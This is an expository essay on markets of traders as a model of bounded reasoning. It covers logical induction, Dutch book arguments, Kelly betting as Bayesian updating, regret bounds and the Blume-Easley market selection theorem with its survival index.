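# Wealth dynamics among traders as a model of bounded reasoning

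## Beliefs as prices and reasoners as markets

A market model of reasoning treats a single reasoner as a market of many traders. Each trader is a rule that decides which bets to buy and sell based on past prices and events. The traders bet on claims, and the price of a bet on a claim serves as the reasoner's probability for that claim. Traders that bet well gain money, which gives them more influence on later prices. The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, developed by a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Economists began studying the same process much earlier, around 1950, when they asked which firms and investors keep their wealth over the long run and which lose it, but they were not modeling minds.

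### What probability theory asks of a reasoner

The market model is meant to address a gap in ordinary probability theory. The theory requires that a logical truth get probability 1 and that, if one claim implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. These rules are easy to follow for a coin toss but far too demanding for arithmetic. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1+1=2 implies that this digit is a 7, because in logic "A implies B" fails only if A is true and B is false. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfectly Bayesian reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The reasoner must know every logical consequence of what it believes, and no reasoner with limited time does. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the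 problem by 1950.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a simpler example. A first-year logic student has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The law is a logical truth, so probability theory requires the student to be certain of it from the start. But a student who starts unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true is surely doing nothing wrong.

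The student is uncertain for a different reason than a gambler is. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer that runs a known program. An onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss that nobody saw, and no amount of thinking will settle that. Or the onlooker may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, in which case thinking is enough. Bayes' theorem explains how to revise beliefs after seeing the coin, but not how to revise them after another hour of thought with no new observations.

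### Prices as probabilities

Suppose a share pays one dollar if a claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. Someone who gives the claim a 60 percent chance expects the share to pay 60 cents on average, so they would want to buy it for less than that and sell it for more. The price at which they have no preference between buying and selling therefore measures how strongly they believe the claim, at least if they value each dollar equally.

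This link between beliefs and bets is the basis of the Dutch book argument, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing and the statistician Bruno de Finetti also put forward. Suppose someone values a share in "rain tomorrow" at 60 cents and a share in "no rain tomorrow" at 50 cents. A bookie sells them both shares for $1.10. Exactly one share will pay a dollar, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets, like this one, that guarantees a loss for one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct such a book against anyone whose prices break any of the probability axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such book exists against prices that obey the axioms, provided the bookie may place only finitely many bets.

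The same argument applies to the logic student, who values a share in Peirce's law at 70 cents. The bookie buys one at that price and collects a dollar, because the law cannot be false. The student has lost 30 cents for sure, so the argument treats them like the person who paid 1.10 dollars for a guaranteed dollar. That seems wrong, because the bookie needed only one logical fact that the student had not yet worked out. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a standard this strict is implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives further reasons for doubt. People can decline to bet. A bookie who lacks the relevant logical truth may bet on the wrong side and hand the incoherent person a sure gain. And someone who has to post odds on a claim they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might do best by guessing 0 or 1, even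 when their evidence supports something in between.

One repair is to narrow what counts as a sure loss. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the only possibilities that matter are those the person has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning. Pettigrew builds on this. Before finishing the truth table, the student has not ruled out a world in which Peirce's law fails, so from the student's point of view the 30-cent loss is not sure. Working through a proof then rules out possibilities, much as looking out of the window does. This verdict on the student seems acceptable, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxations of this sort leave open which probability to assign before the proof arrives.

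Their own repair keeps the bookie but limits its computing power. Roughly, a reasoner's prices are good enough if no reasonably fast betting algorithm can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. The reasoner is then at fault for missing a pattern that a fast algorithm could spot, but not for failing to know a remote digit of π, which a fast bookie does not know either. This change replaces the single all-knowing bookie with many limited ones, and the reasoner begins to resemble a market.

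### A market with two traders

A small market with two traders can illustrate the economists' vocabulary. Each day it either rains or stays dry. Trader A believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and trader B believes it is 0.4. Each starts with 50 dollars. A trader's wealth share is that trader's wealth divided by the total wealth of all traders, so each starts with a share of one half.

The traders can buy two securities, one that pays a dollar only if it rains and one that pays a dollar only if it stays dry. Economists call a security that pays one unit in a single state of the world an Arrow security, after Kenneth Arrow. Since A and B can bet on every outcome, the market is complete. If they could trade only a bond that paid a dollar in either weather, the market would be incomplete, and no money would ever change hands because of their disagreement about rain.

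Both traders split all their money between the two securities in proportion to their beliefs. A puts 40 dollars on rain and 10 on dry, and B puts 20 on rain and 30 on dry. Of the 100 dollars in the market, 60 are on rain, so the rain security costs 60 cents and the dry one 40 cents. If it rains, A ends up with about 67 dollars and B with about 33. If it stays dry, A ends up with 25 dollars and B with 75. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) analyze a general form of this market and show that the price of each security is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth shares. After one rainy day, A's belief has two thirds of the weight in that average, and the price of the rain security rises to 67 cents.

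How exactly this result holds depends on how the traders bet. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected gain and showed that the price then determines their average belief only to within a range centered on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, responded with conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and found that the two are usually close across a broad class of models. The price in a real prediction market therefore only approximates the crowd's probability, and how closely it does so varies. Someone designing a market can choose betting rules that make the two match exactly.

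To say how wrong a trader is, economists use relative entropy. If state s has true probability p(s) and the trader gives it q(s), the relative entropy of the belief is

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where the sum runs over all states. One way to read the formula is as a scoring rule. Score a forecaster each day by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened. Relative entropy is the average daily shortfall against a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and it is zero only for a correct belief. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, trader A's figure (with natural logarithms) is about 0.03 and trader B's about 0.18.

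Errors of the same size can have different relative entropies. With the true chance still at 0.7, a belief of 0.5 has a relative entropy of about 0.08, while a belief of 0.9, which is off by the same amount but in the direction of certainty, has one of about 0.15. A trader who is certain of rain has an infinite relative entropy. In the market above, such a trader bets nothing on dry weather and so loses everything on the first dry day.

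A trader vanishes if its share tends to zero over time, survives if it does not, and dominates if its share tends to one. Blume and Easley define vanishing and surviving by what a trader consumes, but the definitions are equivalent for a trader that spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each period. In the market with A and B, A dominates and B vanishes if each day's weather is independent of the last and the chance of rain is 0.7.

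Two traders can both survive without either dominating. If a fair coin replaces the weather, and one trader gives heads a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4, neither is closer to the truth. Wealth then swings between them forever, and each holds nearly all of it at some times and nearly none at others.

### The market selection hypothesis

These definitions build on an argument about firms. In the middle of the twentieth century, critics of standard economic theory objected that managers had neither the information nor the tools to calculate how to maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed with much of this but thought it mattered less than it seemed, because managers' intentions are irrelevant if only profitable firms survive in the market. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only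 one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving, although none of them planned their route.

Alchian claimed only that firms have to beat their actual competitors. As in a race, the prize goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf." He also thought luck played a large part, and illustrated this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's survival for a century may therefore show only that a great many firms started.

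Stephen Enke took the argument further in 1951, holding that if competition is strong enough, only firms that come close to the best possible policy survive, so economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profits. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that natural selection helps validate the assumption of profit maximization. By the 1960s, economists were applying the idea to investors as well. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that any group with consistently better forecasts would accumulate wealth, which would give its forecasts more weight and move the price closer to the true value. Eugene Fama made the related argument a year later that sophisticated traders spot bubbles early and keep them from growing.

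From here on, "market selection hypothesis" refers to Cootner's version, the one that matters for market models of reasoning. It says that repeated trade moves wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs, so that prices come to reflect those beliefs. Blume and Easley, who began work on the question in 1981 and coined the term, remark that people had long believed this about asset prices "without any apparent justification."

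Tjalling Koopmans raised the basic objection in 1957, when the argument was still about firms. He wrote that if selection is the real ground for believing in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself" and not the maximization, which it brings about only in certain circumstances. Economists should, in other words, model the selection process and see where it leads. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) did this for firms that pay for their inputs out of past earnings. They found that, under reasonable conditions, only profit maximizers kept any capital in the long run, as Friedman had argued, but that the economy did not always become efficient, as he had also argued it would. When capital moves between firms, it changes output, then prices, and then which firms are profitable, so the economy can cycle without ever reaching the efficient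 state that the textbook describes.

The objection also applies to beliefs. In a market of traders, wealth depends on prices and prices depend on who has the wealth, so prices can end up wrong even though bad forecasters lose money. In the two-trader market, A wins only by being less mistaken than the other trader, like the fastest of Alchian's loafers, and the price of rain settles at 80 cents when the true chance is 70 percent.

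### Markets found and markets built

This raises the questions of which traders end up setting the prices and whether letting them do so is a good way for a reasoner to form beliefs. Answering one does not settle the other.

Economists mostly ask whether the selection hypothesis holds in markets that already exist. They take as given what investors believe, how much they save, and which securities are on sale, so the hypothesis may be true of one market and false of another. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) conclude from the modern work that the hypothesis "needs to be qualified." In an incomplete market, for instance, an investor with correct beliefs can lose out by saving too little, while others who are too optimistic about some asset bid up its price.

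By contrast, a person who uses a market as the design for one mind writes the traders, sets their starting wealth, and decides what they may bet on. If traders ruin themselves by spending, the designer can forbid it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) comes close to this view. Its traders divide their wealth according to their beliefs, as A and B do, and the paper treats the whole market as something that learns. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

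Some difficulties remain whatever bookkeeping rule the designer chooses. If none of the traders is a good forecaster, the rule cannot supply one. Extending the model to logic also changes the market. A and B trade with each other, so one's gain is the other's loss, whereas traders in logical induction trade with the reasoner, which posts the prices. A bet on a mathematical sentence may also wait indefinitely for a proof, or never get one, unlike a bet on tomorrow's rain, which pays out tomorrow.

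## How betting in proportion to belief reproduces Bayes' rule

If all traders bet as A and B did in the rain market, the price behaves exactly like a Bayesian reasoner's probability, with wealth shares serving as the reasoner's confidence in each hypothesis. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it assumes the betting rule, which needs its own justification.

### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while others still accept bets at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on every game. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 20 percent a game. But the gambler loses everything at the wire's first error, which happens with probability one if the gambler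 keeps playing.

Suppose instead that the gambler always bets a fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many games about 60 percent of the bets win, so the logarithm of wealth grows per game by about

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

This is largest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2 percent a game. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of successive gains add up, so the law of large numbers applies to their sum. His reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler enjoys money. With probability one, a gambler who bets f = 0.2 eventually gets ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

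The general rule covers any number of states, with an Arrow security for each. Let m(s) be the price of the security for state s, and let the prices sum to 1. A trader who spends a fraction a(s) of their wealth on that security ends up, if s occurs, with a(s)/m(s) times what they had. If the trader's beliefs are q, the expected change in log wealth is

Σ q(s) log( a(s) / m(s) ) = Σ q(s) log a(s) − Σ q(s) log m(s).

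The trader controls only the first sum. Choosing a = q beats any other split by Σ q(s) log( q(s)/a(s) ), which is the relative entropy D(q, a) and so is positive unless a and q are the same. The trader therefore does best by dividing all wealth across the states in proportion to belief, whatever the prices. Kelly wrote that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

Even when traders bet all their wealth, much of it is never at risk. One unit of every security together costs a dollar and pays a dollar, so it is the same as cash. A trader who agrees with the prices therefore in effect holds only cash. One who gives heads a probability p when its price is a lower m has in effect bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on heads and kept the rest. This equivalence fails if the market charges a fee, because bets that cancel each other then lose money.

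People disagree about whether anyone should bet this way. The essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* points out that the fastest-growing strategy does not produce the highest average wealth. With independent bets, someone who wants the highest average should bet everything whenever the odds are favorable. The essay argues that anyone who finds this absurd has preferences closer to the logarithm of money than to money itself. Kelly accepted that the rule depends on reinvestment. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whatever had the highest expected return. The dispute matters less when a designer programs the traders.

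### Three traders and a coin

Three traders start with 100 dollars each and bet on a coin. Their probabilities for heads are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and these never change. Following the Kelly rule, they put 50, 60 and 90 dollars on heads, which is 200 of the 300 dollars in the market. They put the other 100 on tails.

The price follows from a balance between money in and money out. Scale the total wealth to 1, and let trader i have wealth share rᵢ and belief pᵢ. The traders spend Σ rᵢpᵢ on heads. If the coin lands heads, the holders of heads securities collect all the money in the market, so there must be exactly one unit of the security for them to hold. Its price is then what they spent on it:

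price of heads = Σ rᵢ pᵢ.

The price is the same wealth-weighted average as in the rain market, here 200/300, or 0.667. When wealth is equal, as in this first round, the price is the plain average of the beliefs, a known special case that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* reaches the same price by matching net bets, which show who is betting against whom. At a price of 0.667, the 0.9 trader stakes 70 dollars on heads, the 0.5 trader stakes 25 dollars on tails, and the 0.6 trader stakes 10 dollars on tails. If heads comes up, the 0.9 trader wins the 35 dollars that the other two lose.

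Now for the payoffs. Trader i spent rᵢpᵢ on heads at the market price, so after heads

new share = rᵢ × pᵢ / (price of heads).

After tails, the same formula holds with 1 − pᵢ in place of pᵢ and the price of tails in place of the price of heads. Each round multiplies a trader's share by the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by the market's price for it. After heads, the three traders hold shares of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, whereas after tails they would have held 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

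If a single reasoner has three hypotheses about the coin and gives hypothesis i a probability of rᵢ, then by Bayes' rule the probability of hypothesis i after heads is rᵢpᵢ divided by the total probability of heads, Σ rⱼpⱼ. That total is the price, and the formula is the same as the one for trader i's wealth after heads. In the words of Blume and Easley, "the market is a Bayesian learner." Starting wealth corresponds to the prior, wealth after the bets settle to the posterior, and the price to the probability the reasoner gives to heads before the toss.

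The price of heads moves to 0.71 after a toss lands heads and to 0.58 after it lands tails, although no trader has changed their beliefs. One head and one tail, in either order, bring the price to 0.603, as Bayes' rule requires.

Wealth moves among Kelly bettors according to Bayes' rule even when other traders in the market bet differently. After each outcome, the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome. The market price affects both bettors equally, so it cancels out. This explains why Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock still saw Bayesian updating among the Kelly bettors in simulations that included other kinds of trader.

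### Five hundred tosses

Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, so the second trader is right. If the first toss is heads, which is likelier than tails, this trader loses money to the 0.9 trader. The advantage of being right emerges only over many rounds, and relative entropy measures how fast it grows. Each round, the logarithm of the ratio of a wrong trader's wealth to the correct trader's falls on average by the relative entropy of the wrong belief, which is 0.020 for the 0.5 trader and 0.311 for the 0.9 trader.

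| Belief in heads | Share after one head | Share after one tail | Relative entropy | Typical wealth after 500 tosses, relative to the 0.6 trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.020 | about 1 / 24,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.311 | about 1 / (4 × 10⁶⁷) |

The last column multiplies the relative entropy by 500 and undoes the logarithm. It gives the ratios for a run with exactly 300 heads, but the ratios vary widely by chance. With 289 heads, one standard deviation below the mean, the 0.5 trader has about 1/270 of the correct trader's wealth, and with 311 heads about 1/2,000,000. The 0.5 trader has a slightly more than 1 percent chance of still being ahead. After only 50 tosses, the 0.5 trader typically has more than a third as much as the correct trader.

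These ratios are typical values, not averages. The average ratio of a wrong trader's wealth to the correct trader's stays at exactly 1. For the 0.5 trader, each toss multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.6 with probability 0.6 and by 0.5/0.4 with probability 0.4, and the average of these is 1. The wrong trader falls behind in nearly every run, but a few very unlikely runs in which it becomes enormously richer than the correct trader keep the average up. Critics of Kelly's rule point to this gap between growth and average wealth. Results about survival concern the typical run.

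A trader's wealth also depends on how wrong the price is. A Kelly bettor's expected log growth equals the relative entropy of the price minus that of the bettor's beliefs, so it is positive only if, as *KellyBench* (2026) puts it, the bettor's model is "closer to the truth" than the market's. In the first round, the price of 0.667 has a relative entropy of 0.010. The correct trader's log wealth therefore grows by 0.010 in expectation, while the 0.5 trader's falls by 0.010 and the 0.9 trader's by about 0.30. As the price approaches 0.6, the correct trader's gains shrink toward zero because the other traders have little wealth left to lose.

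### A bound for any sequence

So far the coin has had a fixed chance of heads that one trader knew. The most useful result about Kelly markets needs neither assumption. Let L be the market's cumulative log loss, which is the sum over all rounds of log(1/price), taking each time the price of the outcome that occurred. Let Lᵢ be the same sum with trader i's probabilities in place of the prices. Since each round multiplies the trader's share by probability over price, after any number of rounds

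final share = initial share × exp(L − Lᵢ).

No share can be greater than 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1 / initial share).

This proof holds for every trader and every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary to make the market do badly. It also holds however the traders change their forecasts from round to round. Learning theorists call a shortfall against a competitor regret. Here the market's regret against the best trader is at most log 3, or about 1.1, over the entire run, which averages to about 0.002 per toss over 500 tosses.

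The bound grows slowly as traders are added. With 100 equally rich traders the maximum regret is 4.6, and with a million it is 13.8. A designer can therefore include a great many hypotheses in a reasoner with little loss of accuracy, although the computer still has to run them all.

The guarantee is only relative to the best trader. If the coin lands tails 500 times in a row, the best of the three traders is the one who keeps saying 0.5, with a loss of about 347. The market does almost as well, but both results are terrible. The market also cannot do better than its best trader over the whole run. The shares always sum to 1, so at least one trader's share has not fallen, and that trader's cumulative loss is no greater than the market's.

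Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market with more hypotheses. They gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and had them bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price followed the event's observed frequency very closely. In one run they stopped after 15 rounds, when the event had occurred 10 times, and plotted each trader's wealth against the trader's belief. Wealth peaked near a belief of two thirds. The plot matched the curve a Bayesian would get from the same 15 trials after starting with no preference among the possible frequencies, a fit they call "essentially perfect." The algebra guarantees a match for any given set of beliefs, so the simulation mainly shows that 100 traders with random beliefs are enough to approximate a continuous range of hypotheses.

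### Bets that have not settled

The coin traders learn the result of every toss they bet on, but a reasoner often learns less. Suppose the three traders, with equal wealth again, bet on two tosses at once, with a security for each of the four possible results. Someone then reveals only that at least one toss was heads. This rules out two tails, but the bets on the other three results are still open.

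The equivalence still holds if the market values the open bets at its own updated prices. Before the announcement, trader i spent a fraction pᵢ(x) of their wealth on each result x, at a price of m(x). After the traders learn E, each remaining security is worth m(x)/m(E). When we add up the value of the trader's holdings, m(x) cancels, and their wealth has changed by a factor of pᵢ(E)/m(E), the same as if they had bet directly on E from the start. In the example, the traders gave "at least one head" probabilities of 0.75, 0.84 and 0.99, the price was 0.86, and their new shares of wealth are about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38.

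So Kelly bettors do not need to know which question will be answered, as long as they can bet on every detailed outcome. That condition is hard to meet in mathematics, because a student who has not worked out which combinations of claims are possible cannot list the outcomes.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses the same kind of valuation to score forecasts that change before an event is over. Bob and Alice forecast the probability that the home team will win a basketball game, updating at the start of each quarter. Bob's forecasts are 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent, and Alice's are 50, 50, 80 and 80 percent. The home team wins. Their average log losses over the four quarters are equal because they gave the same numbers in a different order.

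If Alice and Bob instead bet against each other, starting with 50 dollars each, the price in the first quarter is 65 percent and Bob effectively stakes 21.43 dollars on the home team. When he lowers his estimate to 50 percent, the price also falls to 50 percent, and his position is worth only 45 dollars. He sells out of it, and then Alice raises her estimate to 80 percent before he does. He finishes with 40.55 dollars and Alice with 59.45. Bob loses money on each revision because he moves to an estimate Alice already holds.

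Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game in which the first side to reach 100 points, with a lead of two, wins. Each test compared a correct model with a flawed one over 10,000 games and measured how often each score ranked the correct model first. When the flawed model gave too much weight to the last ten points, bankrolls ranked the correct model first 96 percent of the time, against 73 percent for average log loss. But when one side had a 53 percent chance of winning each point and the flawed model assumed 50 percent, bankrolls were right 76 percent of the time and average log loss 81 percent. Bankrolls did better when the money carried over from game to game. Across 110 pairings of a correct and an incorrect point probability, they were the most accurate measure in 50 pairings after one game and in 98 after five.

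When every forecast concerns a new question, Kelly bettors who start with equal wealth finish in exactly the order of their cumulative log losses, as the formula for the final share shows. Wealth and log loss differ in Beuoy's tests because averaging the log loss treats hundreds of forecasts of one result as separate tests, not because wealth contains information that log loss leaves out.

Bob would have lost the same 9.45 dollars if the home team had been beaten, because he and Alice agree by the fourth quarter and close out all their bets. Until a bet settles, its value comes from the traders' opinions. So if two models share a mistake, the one that makes it first gains money from the other.

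### What the equivalence assumes

The first requirement is that traders bet as if they were maximizing expected log wealth, as Kelly bettors do. With other preferences, the price can be a different kind of average. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that if a trader with another betting rule forecasts better than the Kelly bettors, a Kelly bettor may still end up with the money, making the price less accurate. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, found that behavior also matters when language models back their forecasts with wagers. If the models report honestly and reinvest everything they win, a version of a standard wagering scheme reproduces Bayesian averaging. But under the standard scheme, a participant who wants the highest expected payoff wagers either nothing or the maximum allowed, so wagers no longer reflect how well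 each participant has forecast.

Kelly bettors of this kind must also ignore what the price reveals about what others know, and the effect of their own bets on the price. Real gamblers cannot always ignore that effect. *KellyBench* mentions that the professional bettor Bill Benter limited his stakes because they moved the odds, and also bet less than the full Kelly amount in case his estimates were wrong.

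Each round, a trader must divide all of its wealth across the outcomes and reinvest what comes back. In Blume and Easley's version, traders spend part of their wealth every period, but they all spend the same fraction, so this doesn't change their shares of total wealth. If one trader spends a larger fraction than another, the shares begin to reflect saving as well as accuracy.

The traders must also all face the same single question each round. It is easy to let traders abstain. A trader who stays out keeps the same share, as if they had agreed with the price, and the bound then applies to the rounds in which they bet. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives such a guarantee for experts who may "sleep" through some questions. Allowing several open questions at once is harder, because bets that make sense individually can together risk more than a trader should. To keep the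 match with Bayes' rule, traders need beliefs about every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question.

Finally, bets have to settle promptly, because a trader's share of the wealth can record past accuracy only once the outcomes are known. Until then, open bets can be valued at current prices. This is enough for a basketball game, which ends the same evening, but a bet on a mathematical sentence that nobody ever settles will only ever have this provisional value.

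## When accurate beliefs win

In the rain and coin markets, every trader bet in proportion to belief and spent the same fraction of wealth as everyone else, but most investors do neither. In 1992 Blume and Easley kept the equal spending but allowed other ways of betting, and traders with accurate beliefs no longer reliably came out ahead. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions* (2000), they found that traders who maximize expected log wealth end up with all the wealth. But if nobody in the market does that, the best forecasters do not necessarily prosper.

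Sandroni let traders choose how much to save and proved that accurate forecasters then win, even if none of them is a Kelly bettor, as long as everyone is equally patient. The proof covers an economy in which people trade assets that yield a perishable good. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, generalized the result to a much wider class of economies and showed that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives.

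### What the theorem assumes

Suppose traders live forever and eat a single good that cannot be stored, such as fruit. Each day one of several states occurs, every trader receives some fruit, and they trade claims on fruit in later states. For now, each day's state is an independent draw from the true probabilities p, and trader i believes the probabilities are qᵢ.

The first assumption is that traders maximize expected utility. Trader i picks a plan for how much to eat after every possible history, and picks the one with the highest expected value, by the trader's own beliefs, of

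Σ βᵢᵗ uᵢ(cₜ).

Here cₜ is consumption on day t and uᵢ converts consumption into utility. The discount factor βᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. If βᵢ is 0.95, utility tomorrow counts for 95 percent as much as the same utility today. Because beliefs and patience multiply utility in this formula, the proof can separate them from the trader's tastes.

The theorem also requires marginal utility, u′(c), the extra utility from eating slightly more, to fall as consumption rises and to grow without limit as consumption nears zero. A trader with such preferences never sells their last fruit in a state they think possible, at any price, so they cannot ruin themselves with one bet, unlike Kelly's gambler, who does so by staking everything on the wire.

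Markets must be complete, so that a trader with correct beliefs can always bet against someone else's mistake. Competitive trade then leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, in which no reallocation could make one trader better off, by their own beliefs, without making another worse off.

Finally, the total amount of fruit must always stay between two positive numbers, f and F. The lower limit rules out an economy in which everyone starves. The upper limit keeps any trader's marginal utility from falling to zero, as it could in an economy that grew forever. *Market Selection*, a paper on how far the theorem extends, shows that accurate traders also win if relative risk aversion is bounded, but that if neither total fruit nor relative risk aversion is bounded, survival depends on how forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk.

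Blume and Easley also leave out traders who rule out a state that can occur, since these would not survive anyway.

### The survival index

Every Pareto-optimal allocation maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, with a fixed weight λᵢ for each trader. In a market, the weights depend on how much each trader's fruit is worth at the start. Let h be a history of t days, and let qᵢ(h) be the probability that trader i gave it at the outset. A little more fruit for trader i after h raises the weighted sum at the rate

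λᵢ βᵢᵗ qᵢ(h) uᵢ′(cᵢ).

This rate must be the same for all traders. If it were higher for one than for another, moving some fruit between them would raise the sum, so the allocation could not have been the best one. Setting the rates for traders i and j equal and rearranging gives

uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (λⱼ/λᵢ) × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × qⱼ(h)/qᵢ(h).

Trader i therefore goes hungry relative to trader j if j is more patient or gave a higher probability to what happened. Now take logarithms and divide by the number of days:

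(1/t) log( uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) ) = (1/t) log(λⱼ/λᵢ) + log βⱼ − log βᵢ + (1/t) log( qⱼ(h)/qᵢ(h) ).

The term with the weights shrinks to zero, so starting wealth stops mattering. For the last term, the law of large numbers implies that each state s occurs on a fraction of days that approaches p(s). The term therefore approaches Σ p(s) log( qⱼ(s)/qᵢ(s) ), which equals D(p, qᵢ) − D(p, qⱼ), the difference between the two traders' relative entropies. Blume and Easley define the survival index of trader i as

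sᵢ = log βᵢ − D(p, qᵢ),

and the right-hand side as a whole then approaches sⱼ − sᵢ.

A trader whose index is below the maximum vanishes. To see why, suppose that sᵢ is lower than sⱼ. With probability one, the ratio of i's marginal utility to j's then grows without limit, roughly as exp(t(sⱼ − sᵢ)). Trader j never consumes more than F, so j's marginal utility never falls below uⱼ′(F), which is positive. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if i's consumption tends to zero.

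A trader with a higher index than everyone else dominates. The proof does not cover ties for the highest index, and Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that some of the tied traders may still vanish. The index combines patience and accuracy, so a patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. When all discount factors are equal, the ranking depends only on relative entropy.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

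A trader's appetite for risk does not appear in the index. The utility function enters the ratio of marginal utilities only to convert consumption into marginal utility, and that conversion is the same every day, while the effects of beliefs and patience compound over time.

Traders A and B from the rain market put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.4, when it is really 0.7. If they have equal weights and equal discount factors, then after 100 days, 70 of them rainy, B's marginal utility is 2⁷⁰/3³⁰ times A's, or about 5.7 million times. If both have logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so A consumes 5.7 million times as much as B. If both are much more cautious, with a marginal utility of 1/c⁵, A consumes only about 22 times as much. B's share of consumption then shrinks at a fifth of the rate, but it still tends to zero.

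The 1992 result was different because traders could not adjust their saving. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but almost all the wealth belongs to people who think it is fair, so the price of heads stays near 0.5. Everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. One small trader knows the true chance and has a marginal utility of 1/√c. This trader puts about 69 percent of their savings on heads, while a Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would put 60. At a Kelly bettor's saving rate, the bolder bet would raise log wealth by only about 0.001 per toss on average, compared with 0.020 for the Kelly bettor. Even a Kelly bettor who wrongly believed the chance was 0.55 would gain 0.015.

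But the bold trader expects such good returns that they save 93.6 percent of their wealth each round, while the Kelly bettor saves 90 percent. The extra saving adds 0.039 to the growth of log wealth, which more than makes up for the poor bet.

If someone building a market as a model of reasoning makes every trader reinvest the same fraction, to stop traders from ruining themselves by spending, then saving can no longer make up for a badly sized bet. The theorem no longer applies, and the betting rule matters again.

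The theorem also requires much more of each trader than the Kelly rule does. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture with code, describes a version in which traders buy everything once, before the first day, at a separate price for each history. With two possible states a day, there are more than a billion 30-day histories. Traders with logarithmic utility can ignore almost all of these prices, because their best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each day and bet the rest by the Kelly rule. Other traders generally need to know future prices. An economist can assume that they do, but in a model of a reasoner with limited computing power, that assumption brings back much of the problem the model was meant to solve.

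### Where prices settle

The survival index also determines long-run prices if the total amount of fruit is the same in every state, so that the only uncertainty is about who gets it. Blume and Easley assume this because, if fruit were scarce on dry days, a claim on dry-day fruit would cost more than the chance of dry weather alone justified, and the correct price would be hard to determine. They also scale the prices of each day's Arrow securities to sum to one.

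If all traders held the same beliefs, prices would equal those beliefs. Blume and Easley show that prices also come close to one trader's beliefs when that trader consumes nearly everything. So if a single trader has the highest survival index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs with probability one.

When traders have equal discount factors, a trader with correct beliefs has a higher index than any trader with wrong ones, and prices converge to the true probabilities. One such trader is enough, however little they own at the start. If nobody is correct but one trader has a lower relative entropy than all the others, prices converge to that trader's beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) restates this for traders who follow fixed investment rules.

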